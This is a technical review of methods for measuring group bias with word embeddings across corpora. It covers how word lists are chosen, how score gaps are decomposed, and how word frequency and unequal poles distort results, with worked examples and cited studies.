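Programs that train embeddings usually drop rare words, because a word that appears in only a few sentences gets a poor vector. Mamakos and colleagues required at least 500 occurrences because this minimum helped the validation of their partisan dimension, but it excluded five of the eleven pairs they had considered, including "righties"/"lefties" and "repubs"/"dems". They removed a pair if either word fell below the minimum in any of four corpora, so a word that was common in three of them could still be removed, along with its partner. The six remaining pairs are ones a newspaper would print. If partisans express most of their scorn through words like "lefties", a bias score built on the remaining labels will miss it.

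Word lists can also differ between corpora unintentionally. text2map, a text-analysis package for the programming language R, stops by default when a word has no vector. Users can set it to remove missing words and print a message instead. With that setting, someone who runs the same script on two corpora and doesn't read the messages can compare two different lists without knowing it.

Antoniak and Mimno (2021) point out in *Bad Seeds* that names are often missing from a corpus. When van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated that work, they had to leave some lists of words for Black and white people out of their results for some corpora because the models lacked the words. Partisan corpora have the same problem with politicians, since a senator whom one side's forums attack every day may hardly appear in the other's.

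Translation also introduces mismatches between word lists. In *A Computational Analysis of the Dehumanisation of Migrants from Syria and Ukraine*, Caporusso, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted Mendelsohn and colleagues' measures to Slovene news. They compared 8,556 articles from 2015–16, during the migration that followed the war in Syria, with 8,470 from 2022–23, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They concluded that coverage of migration became more negative and more intense, but that the later coverage dehumanized Ukrainian migrants less than other migrants.

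The English word "migrant" covers both sexes, whereas Slovene has a masculine "migrant" and a feminine "migrantka". Caporusso and colleagues left out the feminine forms because they were rare and occurred almost only in the later corpus. This let them use the same six masculine nouns for both periods. But most of the adults who fled Ukraine were women, so the appearance of feminine forms was part of the change in how newspapers wrote about migrants, and the list excludes it.

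Over longer periods, the words used for a group also change. *Identifying and predicting stereotype change in large-scale language* tracks 72 social groups in English text from 1900 to 2015. The word "schizophrenia" entered the language only around 1910, so the list for that group also includes the older terms "paranoia" and "dementia praecox". "Paranoia" is now also an everyday word for suspicion, so including it fills a gap in the early decades but brings in another meaning in the later ones.

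The researchers required every group to have at least one available word in every period. This rule excluded asexual people, for example, because the corpora lacked labels for them in some periods. Each included group therefore has a score for every decade, but the words used to calculate it can change. The study's Google Books embeddings cover about 13,000 words in 1800 and over 71,000 in 1990, so a list of synonyms can be much fuller at the end of a series than at the start.

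### Splitting a gap between the corpora and the lists

Suppose a researcher has scored one corpus with one list and another corpus with another list, and the scores differ. Some of the gap may come from the text and some from the words. Write S(L, C) for the bias score that list L gives in corpus C. Then

S(L₁, C₁) − S(L₂, C₂) = [S(L₁, C₁) − S(L₁, C₂)] + [S(L₁, C₂) − S(L₂, C₂)]

The first bracket is the part due to the corpora, since only the corpus changes, and the second is the part due to the lists, since only the list changes. The term they share, S(L₁, C₂), cancels.

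Here is an invented example with two island forums, northern and southern, whose members both set themselves apart from people on the mainland. The northerners have a rude name for mainlanders, "mudfoot". The numbers are projections on a moral dimension:

| Word | Northern forum | Southern forum |
|---|---|---|
| islander (in-group) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| villager (in-group) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| mainlander (out-group) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
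| foreigner (out-group) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| mudfoot (out-group) | −0.26 | no vector |

The in-group words average 0.08 in both forums. The out-group words average −0.08 in the north and 0.01 in the south, so the bias scores are 0.16 and 0.07. One nickname creates the whole gap of 0.09 and makes the northerners seem to favour themselves more than twice as strongly as the southerners. On the four words that both forums use, the scores are identical at 0.07.

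The formula above can't deliver this result, because it asks for the score of the northern list in the southern forum, where "mudfoot" has no vector. Changing the list before the corpus avoids the problem:

S(L₁, C₁) − S(L₂, C₂) = [S(L₁, C₁) − S(L₂, C₁)] + [S(L₂, C₁) − S(L₂, C₂)]

Now the list accounts for 0.16 − 0.07 = 0.09 and the corpora for 0.07 − 0.07 = 0. If each forum had a nickname that the other lacked, neither order would work. A researcher could then go through L₀, the list of words that both corpora contain:

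S(L₁, C₁) − S(L₂, C₂) = [S(L₁, C₁) − S(L₀, C₁)] + [S(L₀, C₁) − S(L₀, C₂)] + [S(L₀, C₂) − S(L₂, C₂)]

Each outer bracket gives the effect of one corpus's extra words, and the middle bracket gives the difference between the corpora on their shared words. This version works whenever the shared list has words for both groups and both poles.

Even when every word has a vector in both models, the split between corpora and lists can depend on which is changed first. Suppose the southerners do say "mudfoot", but as friendly teasing, with a projection of −0.14, and the researcher left it off the southern list. The northern list would then score 0.12 in the southern forum. Changing the corpus first assigns 0.04 to the corpora and 0.05 to the lists, while changing the list first assigns nothing to the corpora and 0.09 to the lists. Both splits are correct, because the nickname lowers the out-group's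 average more in the north than in the south, and that extra 0.04 depends on the word and the forum together. Averaging the two orders gives 0.02 for the corpora and 0.07 for the lists but hides this joint effect, so it is better to report both orders.

The part due to the lists isn't necessarily an error, since the northerners did coin an insult, which is evidence of hostility. But the split can't explain why the southern list lacks one. Members of the southern forum may think better of mainlanders. They may also use a two-word insult, their moderators may delete insults, or they may use a nickname that occurs 480 times when the minimum for inclusion is 500.

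How much damage a single word can do depends on the length of the list. Adding a word with projection x to a list of n words whose average is m moves the average by

(x − m) / (n + 1)

"Mudfoot" changes the list's average score by (−0.26 − 0.01) / 3 = −0.09. With a list of twenty mild words that had the same average, the change would be about −0.01. A longer list makes the score less sensitive to one odd word, but also to an insult that people use every day.

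### How far results depend on the words

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. In seven of the papers, researchers reused lists from earlier work on bias. To test how much the lists mattered, Antoniak and Mimno trained word2vec on corpora of a size that a social scientist might have, from 7 million words of the *New York Times* to 99 million words of Wikipedia. They trained 20 models on resampled versions of each corpus to separate the effect of the word lists from the effect of the particular texts.

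Antoniak and Mimno took six published lists of words for women and measured how close each was to the average of WEAT's unpleasant words, in reviews of romance novels and in reviews of history and biography. The lists agreed in the romance reviews but varied widely in the history and biography reviews. Depending on the list, a researcher asking which kind of review portrays women more negatively would find either no significant difference or a much larger one. Antoniak and Mimno saw similar variation in the Google News embedding, so small corpora don't fully explain it.

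These six lists were not really interchangeable. One starts with "woman", "girl" and "she", another with "lady", "nun" and "heroine", and a third with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny". Nuns and nannies probably have different reputations in history books, so some of the variation in results reflects differences in what the lists measure rather than an unstable method. Someone who reads only that a paper measured bias against "women" cannot tell which kind of list it used.

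They also measured how well a dimension separates the lists that define it by ranking the whole vocabulary along it, taking the difference between the two lists' average ranks, and scaling the result from 0 to 1. Lists of female and male relatives such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.91. A pair of lists that included "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" in one and "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards" in the other scored 0.38. Two lists of surnames for Black and white Americans scored 0.05, which isn't surprising, since both included "harris" and "robinson". Across artificial lists of frequency-matched nouns, a single direction explained less of the variation between pairs when the two lists' average vectors were more similar (r = −0.67).

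They also found that shuffling how the words were paired drastically changed the results for gender, but they computed these dimensions as principal components. The finding doesn't apply to studies that draw a dimension from one pole's average to the other's, because that dimension stays the same however the words are paired. For social class, shuffling the pairs even produced a component that explained more of the variation than the intended pairs did, so a high share of explained variation doesn't prove that a direction means what its words suggest.

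The original code was not public, so Van der Togt and colleagues rebuilt all of this work from the paper's description. They obtained most of the same results. Published lists for women again differed greatly in their closeness to "unpleasant". The link between similar lists and weak dimensions held in Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but it was nearly absent or slightly reversed in the two sets of book reviews. A rule for choosing good words in one corpus may therefore fail in another.

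An earlier study found much more stability. Rozado (2019), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, tested seven ready-made embeddings for bias along lines such as gender, ethnicity, age, religion and politics. Rozado built each dimension from group words, such as conservative and liberal terms, then projected onto it 3,623 words that a dictionary marks as positive or negative. This reverses the usual roles of group words and pole words, but the dot product is the same either way.

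Rozado then deleted a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the words that formed each dimension, repeated this 500 times and averaged the results. With a quarter of the words removed, the results were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Larger cuts often shrank the measured bias but rarely reversed its direction, and long lists of first names gave similar results even with three-quarters of the names removed. The choice of positive and negative words also mattered little, as results from different sentiment dictionaries correlated at 0.84 on average. The exception was WEAT's list of 50 words, which roughly agreed with the larger dictionaries but found no difference between men and women, whereas most of the others linked women with positive words.

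This doesn't show that short lists are safe to use across corpora, for three reasons. First, Rozado reported averages over all 500 repetitions and all seven models, and an average can keep its sign even if the sign flips in many single draws. Second, the test checked whether a bias changed direction, whereas a comparison between corpora depends on its size. If deleting words halves a score in one corpus and doesn't change it in the other, the gap between the corpora changes even though both scores keep their signs. Third, deleting words at random leaves a list that the same person chose with the same idea in mind, which is a gentler test than replacing it with somebody else's.

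A little algebra shows how much gentler. Suppose each difference between paired pole words has length one, and any two differences have a cosine of r, whether they come from the same list or from two lists of the same kind. Two dimensions built from separate lists of n pairs then have a cosine of

n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Psychologists use the same formula to predict how a questionnaire's reliability grows with the number of questions. If r is 0.1 and each list has 20 pairs, two separate lists give dimensions with a cosine of 0.69, but a dimension built from 15 of those 20 pairs has a cosine of 0.95 with the full one. Rozado's result and Antoniak and Mimno's are therefore compatible, because removing a quarter of a list's words can barely change its dimension even when an equally good list gives a rather different one.

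The formula also explains why parallel differences help. With six pairs, the number in Mamakos and colleagues' partisan dimension, raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the cosine between two such lists from 0.40 to 0.72. With 18 pairs, as in their moral dimension, the cosine rises from 0.67 to 0.89. According to text2map's *Evaluate anchor sets in defining semantic directions*, Boutyline and Johnston compared several reliability measures in 2023 and found that a dimension's accuracy was best explained by PairDir, which measures how parallel the differences between paired words are. text2map can also compute PairDir over every combination of a word from one pole with a word from the other, which allows for poles of unequal length.

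PairDir needs no human ratings, so a researcher can compute it separately in each corpus. If the moral pairs are much less parallel in one community's model, its projections may be weaker for that reason alone. However, a high value doesn't guarantee that the pairs capture a moral difference. "Ethical" and "unethical", "just" and "unjust", and "lawful" and "unlawful" probably differ in parallel ways partly because they share the prefix "un-", so a list of only such pairs could score very high by capturing the prefix instead.

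Erk and Apidianaki found that dimensions built from word pairs can fail even in models trained on huge general corpora. A size dimension exaggerated the size of bees and ants, and a wealth dimension placed tights and stockings too high. A similar error in the position of "immigrants" on a moral dimension would be much harder to notice than an error in the size of an ant, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

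### When the same word means different things

Using an identical word list for every corpus doesn't solve the problem either, because a word's meaning can change substantially from one community to another. An and colleagues designed SemAxis for this reason. In Australia, the Liberal Party is the main centre-right party, and a republican is someone who wants to replace the monarch with an Australian head of state. A researcher who applied the American party labels to Australian forums would find vectors for all of them and get no warning from the software, but would assign some of the labels to the wrong side.

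Events can alter pole words in the same way. Caporusso and colleagues removed disease terms from their list of disgust words, leaving 76, because the Covid-19 pandemic fell between their two periods and newspapers wrote about infection in connection with everyone for two years. The standard list of unpleasant words contains "cancer", and Antoniak and Mimno warn that some datasets may mention it more often in connection with some demographic groups than others. A group could then look unpopular in a corpus of health news but not in one of sports news, even if the word list and attitudes towards the group were the same.

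The study of 72 groups tried to measure how much such changes matter. For each label, the researchers computed the cosine distance between its vectors in successive periods, averaged the distances for each group, and included the average in their statistical models of stereotype change. They report that this drift in meaning never significantly predicted the change, but their results for individual corpora show that it was significant at the 5% level in three of twelve models: for the content and warmth of stereotypes in Google Books, and for their valence in the *New York Times*. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average across twelve models, so the drift of labels may explain some of the change in some corpora.

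Testing every word for a change in meaning and dropping those that fail would remove much of the bias a study is trying to measure. A researcher could compute the cosine similarity of "liberal" with a thousand shared words in each model, correlate the two sets of numbers, and keep the word only if the correlation is high. But a community that despises liberals also uses the word in different contexts from a community that admires them, so this test would drop the words about which the communities disagree most. A fairer test would compare "liberal" only with words that carry little judgement, such as the names of offices, institutions and places. If "liberal" is close to "Canberra" in one corpus and "Senate Democrats" in the other, its referent has changed, but if only its closeness to "corrupt" has changed, the word can still be used in both corpora.

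### Shared lists and lists matched by role

Researchers can either use only words that every corpus contains or let the words differ and match them by role. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) used shared words in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*. They measured how strongly words for home, work and politics were associated with women rather than men, using a separate embedding for each year from 1900 to 1999, and kept only words present in all 100 models. This rule, together with the removal of a few explicitly gendered words such as "housewife", cut the home list from 148 words to 85 and the work list from 837 to 551.

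Using only words that appear in every corpus prevents false jumps caused by words entering or leaving the list between two years. But words that survive a century are likely to be general. The list therefore omits new and vanished kinds of jobs, where a change in women's work might well appear first. In partisan corpora, a shared list also excludes the words each side has invented for the other, so it will often understate hostility.

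In one of its analyses, the 72-group study instead matched positive and negative words by role. The researchers started with eight words whose meanings had barely changed (good, pleasant, excellent, wonderful, bad, unpleasant, horrible and nasty) and used them to find ten positive and ten negative words for each decade. In Google Books, the positive list for 1900 includes "agreeable", while the list for 2000 includes "lovely" and "nice". In the negative lists, "terrible" and "awful" replaced "disagreeable" and "frightful". The lists adapt to the language of the time, but they also pick up stray entries such as "humouredly" in the 1900 list, presumably a fragment of "good-humouredly".

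Scores from these lists correlated with the study's main measure of valence at 0.61 for a group's average over the whole period, and at 0.46 for the direction and strength of its trend. These figures don't isolate the effect of the word lists, because the main measure is also calculated differently, by averaging the valence of the ten traits most associated with a group. They suggest that the two methods' results match less closely for change over time than for average levels, and people usually compare corpora to find change.

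Researchers can match words by role according to whom the words refer to, whether members of the group use them about themselves, and whether annotators who see them in context agree that they name the same group. Tone can't be a criterion, because pairing each side's insults so that they are equally insulting removes the difference that the bias score is supposed to measure.

The case for varying words between corpora is stronger for group words than for pole words. Pole words define the scale, so changing them gives every word in the vocabulary a new position. Changing group words only changes which words the researcher places on the scale. "Dementia praecox" in 1905 and "schizophrenia" in 1995 can name the same patients, and using one label for both years would measure nothing in one of them. So shared pole words and role-matched group words seem the best default, provided the researcher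 also reports the score on shared group words.

Reporting both scores matters most for slurs. An earlier study by the same team as the 72-group study tested the effect of adding a racial slur, common in historical books, to the list for Black people. The traits most associated with the group became more negative, but the conclusions about how its image had changed over time held. This would be expected if the slur lowered the score by a similar amount in every decade, since a constant shift cancels when one decade is subtracted from another. But if publishers stop printing a slur halfway through the series, the score will jump at that point even if no other word's position changes.

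### Checks on a word list

*Leave-one-out tests* can identify individual words that don't belong in a list. Erk and Apidianaki describe a version for pole words that Lucy and colleagues proposed in 2022. The researcher removes one word, builds the dimension from the rest, and checks whether the removed word falls nearer its own pole. The word has to be removed first because its vector shifts its pole toward it, which would make almost any word look suitable. Running the test separately in each corpus can reveal a difference in meaning. If "defy" falls on the immoral side in one community's model and on the moral side in the other's, it shouldn't define the scale for both.

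The researcher drops each group word in turn and recomputes the gap between the corpora. In the island example, dropping "mainlander" or "foreigner" leaves a substantial gap, but dropping "mudfoot" reduces it to zero, so "mudfoot" is the word to investigate.

Resampling the words gives the score a margin of error but doesn't identify which word is responsible for a difference. In each of 1,000 rounds per year, Sakai and colleagues drew as many words as the original lists contained, with replacement, and recomputed the score. The middle 95% of these scores forms an interval. With their long lists, the intervals were too narrow to see in the charts. Short lists give wider intervals. With only three out-group words, "mudfoot" would be absent from (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the northern draws, and the gap between the forums would nearly vanish in those rounds. When two corpora share a list, the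 researcher should draw the same words for both in each round, so that any effect a word has equally on both scores cancels out.

Resampling treats the word list as a random sample of the words that could have been on it. Researchers don't choose words at random, so the resulting interval can't account for a whole type of word that nobody thought to include. It also doesn't account for chance variation in the text. To address that variation, Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, recommend averaging over models trained on resampled corpora, especially when the corpus is small. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) separates inconsistency due to the random seed used in training, the scoring rule and the words.

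Two other methods test a list against a case where the answer is known. *Bias Silhouette Analysis* requires one reference embedding that is biased and one that isn't, and applies a bias measure to both using many subsets of the word lists. In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2025) simulate documents made of the words that define a dimension, replace those words step by step with random ones, and measure how the documents' similarity to the dimension changes. If the list defines a clear direction, the similarity should fall as the share of random words grows. Both tests can show that a list works badly in one corpus, but not that it means the same thing in two corpora.

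### Using the rest of the vocabulary as a yardstick

Even a shared list can produce larger numbers in one model than in another. Mamakos and colleagues dealt with this by restating every word's projection p relative to all the words in the same model:

z = (p − average projection) / standard deviation of the projections

If the gap between in-group and out-group words is 0.08 in a model whose projections have a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.04 in a model whose projections have a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap is 0.8 standard deviations in both. Subtracting one group's score from the other's cancels the model's average projection, so only the standard deviation matters for a bias score.

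Dividing by the standard deviation can remove a real difference between communities, because one that moralizes everything may spread its whole vocabulary widely along the moral dimension. The standard deviation also depends on which words a model contains, and two models rarely contain the same ones. A larger corpus has thousands of extra words above the minimum frequency, and these change the standard deviation without any change in how people write about the groups. Computing it from the words that both models share avoids the second problem.

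Caporusso and colleagues used shared words more directly. They drew 1,000 random words that both corpora contained. For each one they subtracted its cosine similarity with the average disgust vector from its cosine similarity with the average migrant vector. This gave 1,000 differences per corpus, and they compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions. If the shared words varied equally in all directions, the spread of these differences would be proportional to

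√(2 − 2 cos(migrant, disgust))

so a narrower spread would mean that the corpus places migrants closer to disgust. The procedure needs no alignment between the two embedding spaces, which makes it easy to apply to new corpora.

The test's p-values need careful interpretation because they depend on how many words the researcher chooses to draw. With 1,000 words per corpus, the two cumulative distributions must differ by about 0.06 at some point to be significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 words, about 0.02 is enough. The articles are the same in both cases, so the smaller p-value isn't additional evidence about how newspapers write about migrants. The test also responds to any change in the distribution, not only a change in its average, so a significant result alone doesn't show that the portrayal of migrants moved toward or away from disgust.

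Mamakos and colleagues' own check was simpler. Their correlations between partisanship and morality used every word in each model, so words that only one group of users wrote often could have caused the differences. They recomputed all four correlations on the 16,902 words that the four models had in common:

| Users and setting | All words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing, own side's subreddits | −0.24 | −0.22 |
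| Left-wing, mixed company | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Right-wing, own side's subreddits | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Right-wing, mixed company | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Removing every word peculiar to one setting hardly changes the drop among right-wing users, from 0.28 to 0.27, which is strong evidence that those words don't explain it. The check doesn't show whether the remaining words mean the same thing to both sides, and it can't recover the five pairs that the researchers had already excluded. They could estimate what those pairs would have added by rebuilding the partisan dimension with "repubs" and "dems" in each corpus that contains both, and measuring how much its direction changes.

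## Word frequency and poles of unequal weight, 2022 to 2026

Two corpora analysed with the same word list can mention the groups at very different rates. A newspaper may mention its own town's people thousands of times and a neighbouring minority a few dozen times. This difference in frequency alone can produce a bias score, even if the newspaper describes both groups in the same terms.

### How counts become a score

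The clearest demonstration that word frequency alone can distort similarity comes from *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022). The researchers shuffled the words of English Wikipedia and trained embeddings on the result. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no pair of words should have been more similar than any other. Instead, words that occurred about 10,000 times or more had high cosine similarities with one another. This happened with word2vec, GloVe and a related method called FastText, under all 78 combinations of training settings they tried.

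The same distortion affects bias scores. In Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) computed gender scores in shuffled text and found that more frequent words leaned further toward the male words. *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) reports that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words lie closer to men than to women, and takes this as direct evidence that everyday English treats men as the default. But some of this result could come from the greater frequency of male pronouns.

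Changing word counts in unshuffled text can even reverse a result. Valentini and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word was rare. The remaining sentences portrayed men in much the same way as before because they were a random sample. Yet in the GloVe vectors, "war" and "battle" then scored as more female than "hostess". Scores for "african" against "european" and "rich" against "poor" shifted similarly.

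A rough model shows when counts matter. Suppose every word vector has length one and a component f along a shared frequency direction, with a larger f for more common words. Multiplying out WEAT's association leaves one term that has nothing to do with meaning:

spurious bias = (mean f of in-group words − mean f of out-group words) × (mean f of moral words − mean f of immoral words)

If these means are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the community appears to favour itself by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, regardless of what it writes about either group. The term is zero if the two groups are equally frequent or if the two poles are. Researchers can shrink it by choosing pole words of similar frequency, since they can't control how often a community mentions its rivals.

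The double difference between opposing communities doesn't reliably remove this error. If each side mentions itself more than its rivals, the error is 0.04 in the left's model and −0.04 in the right's, so subtracting overstates favouritism by 0.08. If each side writes mostly about its rivals, as partisan forums may, subtracting understates favouritism by 0.08.

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 American first names appear in copies or approximations of the text used to train four language models. White men's names had the highest median count in every corpus. In Wikipedia, the median was 28,455 for White men's names and 1,566 for Black women's. In BERT, rarer minority names also tended to lie closer to unpleasant words, with a rank correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness.

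The evidence that positive and negative poles differ in word frequency is more disputed. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, studied 1,034 English words rated from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average rating was 0.05, but rose to 0.31 when each word was weighted by its frequency on the web. Dodds and Frank (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, also found more positive words than negative ones among 100,000 words from 10 languages, but reported that this surplus hardly depended on frequency. They argue that word lists chosen by experts, like those Garcia and colleagues used, don't reflect the frequencies of natural language.

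A researcher can compute a bias score without settling this dispute, because only the pole words matter and a program can count them in seconds. In Mamakos and colleagues' 18 moral pairs, the words at the immoral pole are probably rarer because of the negated words. The imbalance may reverse for threat, since war reporting could use "dangerous" more often than "harmless".

Unequal poles also make it easy to manufacture a result. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst showed in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) that they could make WEAT classify the same word as more male or more female, with high statistical significance, by their choice of attribute words.

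### Anti-Black bias scores in 214 metropolitan areas

In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues tested whether WEAT scores for different parts of the United States reflect racial attitudes there. They had 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas, posted between 2010 and 2014. Many areas had too little text to train a good separate model, so the researchers first trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets pooled from all the areas. For each area, they then trained a copy of this model further on 500,000 local tweets, and averaged the results of five such runs.

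They scored each area's model with the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues' original tests. A higher score meant White names were more pleasant relative to Black names. They compared the scores with residential segregation, two measures from surveys of White residents, and two from people who took the race IAT online: their IAT results and how much more warmly they said they felt toward White than Black Americans.

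The table gives standardized regression coefficients, which show how many standard deviations each measure differs between areas whose WEAT scores are one standard deviation apart:

| Controls | IAT bias | Warmer feelings toward White people | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Social and economic conditions | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
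| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of name mentions | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five relationships were statistically significant without controls, and they remained so after the researchers controlled for poverty, education, population size and density, rural households and region. But none remained significant after the researchers controlled for Black names' share of all name mentions.

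Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the WEAT score was mostly a noisy measure of how rare Black names were in each area's tweets. They attribute this to embeddings grouping frequent words with positive ones. They cite the Garcia and Dodds papers for the claim that positive words are more frequent, but only the Garcia paper clearly supports it.

Even without its last row, the table gave reason for suspicion, because areas with more anti-Black WEAT scores had more bias on the IAT but less racial resentment among white residents. The areas' racial makeup could explain this. The IAT averages include Black participants, who tend to show less preference for White people, so a large Black population lowers an area's average. The resentment figures include only white respondents. Van Loon and colleagues found that the Black share of the population explained more than half of the variation in the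 Black share of name mentions. An area with few Black residents would therefore tend to have a high WEAT score and a high average IAT score, even if its residents' attitudes were no different from those of people elsewhere.

The study shows that differences in WEAT scores between corpora shouldn't be read as differences in attitude without checking how often each corpus mentions the groups. It doesn't prove that the scores contain no information about attitudes. All five coefficients kept their signs with the control for names, and a result that isn't significant can still reflect a real but weak relationship. The study's evidence is strongest for the IAT, where the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.06. For segregation, the coefficient was −0.12 both with the ordinary controls and with the control for names.

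The training method may also have made frequency matter more than it would elsewhere because, as in the Discord study, a name that a community seldom uses stays close to the shared starting point. Models trained from scratch don't have this problem, though they do have the one that appears in shuffled text. The study also does little to explain why web text as a whole associates Black names with unpleasant words. Frequency may contribute to that association, but even if it explains why areas differ, it need not explain the average they share.

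### Neutral words that aren't at zero

Word frequency is one reason the two ends of a dimension may carry unequal weight. In *Whose Centre Holds?* (*Social Science Computer Review*, June 2026), Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus looked for such an imbalance in race dimensions. They subtracted the average vector of European names from that of sub-Saharan African names, so positive scores fell on the Black side and negative scores on the White side. The names came from *Anchoring race*, an earlier study that found such names give more stable dimensions than American names and match people's ratings best.

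The researchers then projected 180 everyday words, such as names of tools and places, which should have clustered around zero. GPT-5 had suggested the candidates, five people had rated how racially associated each one was, and the researchers had kept only words with an average rating of "mostly neutral" or better. The raters agreed no better than chance on individual words, perhaps because most of the words were neutral and differed little in racial association.

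In Wiki-News, an embedding trained on Wikipedia and other web and news text, at least 99% of the neutral words fell on the White side. Their mean ranged from −0.24 to −0.31, depending on which African countries the names came from. The neutral words leaned only slightly toward the White side in the South African and Google News embeddings, and not at all for Nigerian names in the South African model.

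To check whether a few names were responsible, the researchers drew 80% of the names at random 1,000 times and rebuilt the dimension each time. These are the results for all the names together:

| Embedding | Mean of neutral words | 95% interval | Dominant pole (share of draws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-News | −0.31 | −0.33 to −0.29 | Black (59%) |
| South African news | −0.04 | −0.04 to −0.03 | White (100%) |
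| Google News | −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.03 | Black (100%) |

The mean was on the White side in every draw from every model. Ohamadike and colleagues interpret this as a sign that whiteness is a cultural default, the category that writers leave unmentioned. They had expected the lean to be strongest in the two news models and suggest that Wiki-News was too small to represent Black people's lives well. But Wiki-News was trained on 16 billion tokens, far more than the 1.3 million articles behind the South African model, so size alone is a poor explanation.

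They also tested word frequency. It explained less than 17% of the variation in the neutral words' positions, and they conclude that it accounts for only a small part of the lean. But that percentage measures differences among the 180 neutral words, so it would miss a shift they all share. Their other test, which used 189 rare neutral words instead, is more informative. Wiki-News still leaned strongly toward the White side, but the South African lean nearly disappeared and Google News leaned slightly toward the Black side. So frequency could account for most of the lean in those two models, but the lean in Wiki-News needs another explanation.

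A moral or threat dimension can have the same fault. If ordinary words average 0.10 on the moral scale, an out-group word at 0.04 has a positive score but ranks as less moral than a typical word. If this shift depends on word frequency, subtracting one group's score from the other's removes it only when the two groups' words are equally frequent.

### When one pole does most of the work

The last column of the table concerns a separate problem, the unequal weight of the two poles. The researchers measured how well a word's closeness to each set of names, taken alone, predicted its position on the combined dimension. If the poles mattered equally, both predictions would be about equally good. For Nigerian and European names in Google News, the share of variation explained by the Black pole was 0.62 higher than the share explained by the other pole. In 87% of comparisons, the dominant pole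 was the one where the words' similarities varied more.

This follows largely from subtraction. Suppose the words' similarities to African names have a standard deviation of 0.10, their similarities to European names have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two correlate at 0.5. Subtracting the European similarity from the African one then gives a score that correlates at 0.87 with similarity to African names and at 0 with similarity to European names. Knowing only a word's similarity to European names would therefore not help predict its score, even though the formula uses both poles.

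If similarities to "immoral" words vary much more than similarities to "moral" words, a moral dimension is close to a measure of immorality alone. It then has the weaknesses of Mendelsohn and colleagues' disgust measure, where coverage of an epidemic could look like contempt. Adding more moral words to balance the lists won't necessarily help, because the imbalance depends on how much the similarities vary.

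### Remedies and their limits

Reporting each pole separately shows which one accounts for a difference between groups. *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* (2025) computes each group's average similarity to positive words and to negative words before subtracting, so both numbers are available. Suppose an in-group has similarities of 0.30 with "moral" and 0.22 with "immoral", for a score of 0.08. An out-group could score 0.06 lower either because the community associates it less with virtue (0.24 and 0.22) or because the community associates it more with vice (0.30 and 0.28).

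However, word frequency affects the separate similarities more than the difference between them. A rare word tends to have a lower similarity with any common word, so an out-group could score 0.24 instead of 0.30 on "moral" only because the community seldom mentions it.

Researchers can set a zero point by subtracting a baseline, the average projection of neutral words, from each group's projection. This helps them see whether a community rates its own group above the ordinary level or its rivals below it. Subtracting the same baseline from both groups leaves the gap between them unchanged, so correcting a false gap this way would require a different baseline for each group. It is also unclear which words are neutral, since replacing common words with rare ones reversed the lean in Google News. A better baseline for each group word would be a set of words for people, such as occupations,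 that appear about as often as the group word in the same corpus.

*WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about veterans and internally displaced people, applies a similar idea to a language model's outputs. It compares the probability of each sentence about a group with that of the same sentence about "people", then checks whether naming the group raises the probability of the stereotype more than that of its opposite. A rare group noun lowers the probability of both sentences, so the comparison cancels much of the effect of rarity.

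Matching pole words on frequency is the simplest protection. Valentini and colleagues recommend it but warn that balancing many words at once is hard. It is harder still with two corpora, because a pair that matches in one may not match in the other.

Regression can control for frequency across more words. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, found that abstract words lie closer to "male" than concrete ones do in most of 12 language models. For single words, the average correlation between masculinity and concreteness was −0.085, and the coefficient after controlling for frequency was −0.091. The pattern also held within each fifth of the vocabulary, grouped by frequency, which matters because the effect of frequency may not be linear. They had tens of thousands of words. Researchers with six labels per group can't fit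 a reliable regression to those labels, but they can estimate how frequency affects moral scores across the whole vocabulary and subtract the predicted effect from each label's score.

Downsampling changes the corpus instead of the scores. The researcher deletes random sentences about the more frequent group until both groups have equal counts, then retrains the model. Deleting sentences also lowers the counts of the other words in them, so the researcher should repeat the deletion several times and average the results. Copying sentences about the rarer group avoids losing text, but the copies add no new contexts.

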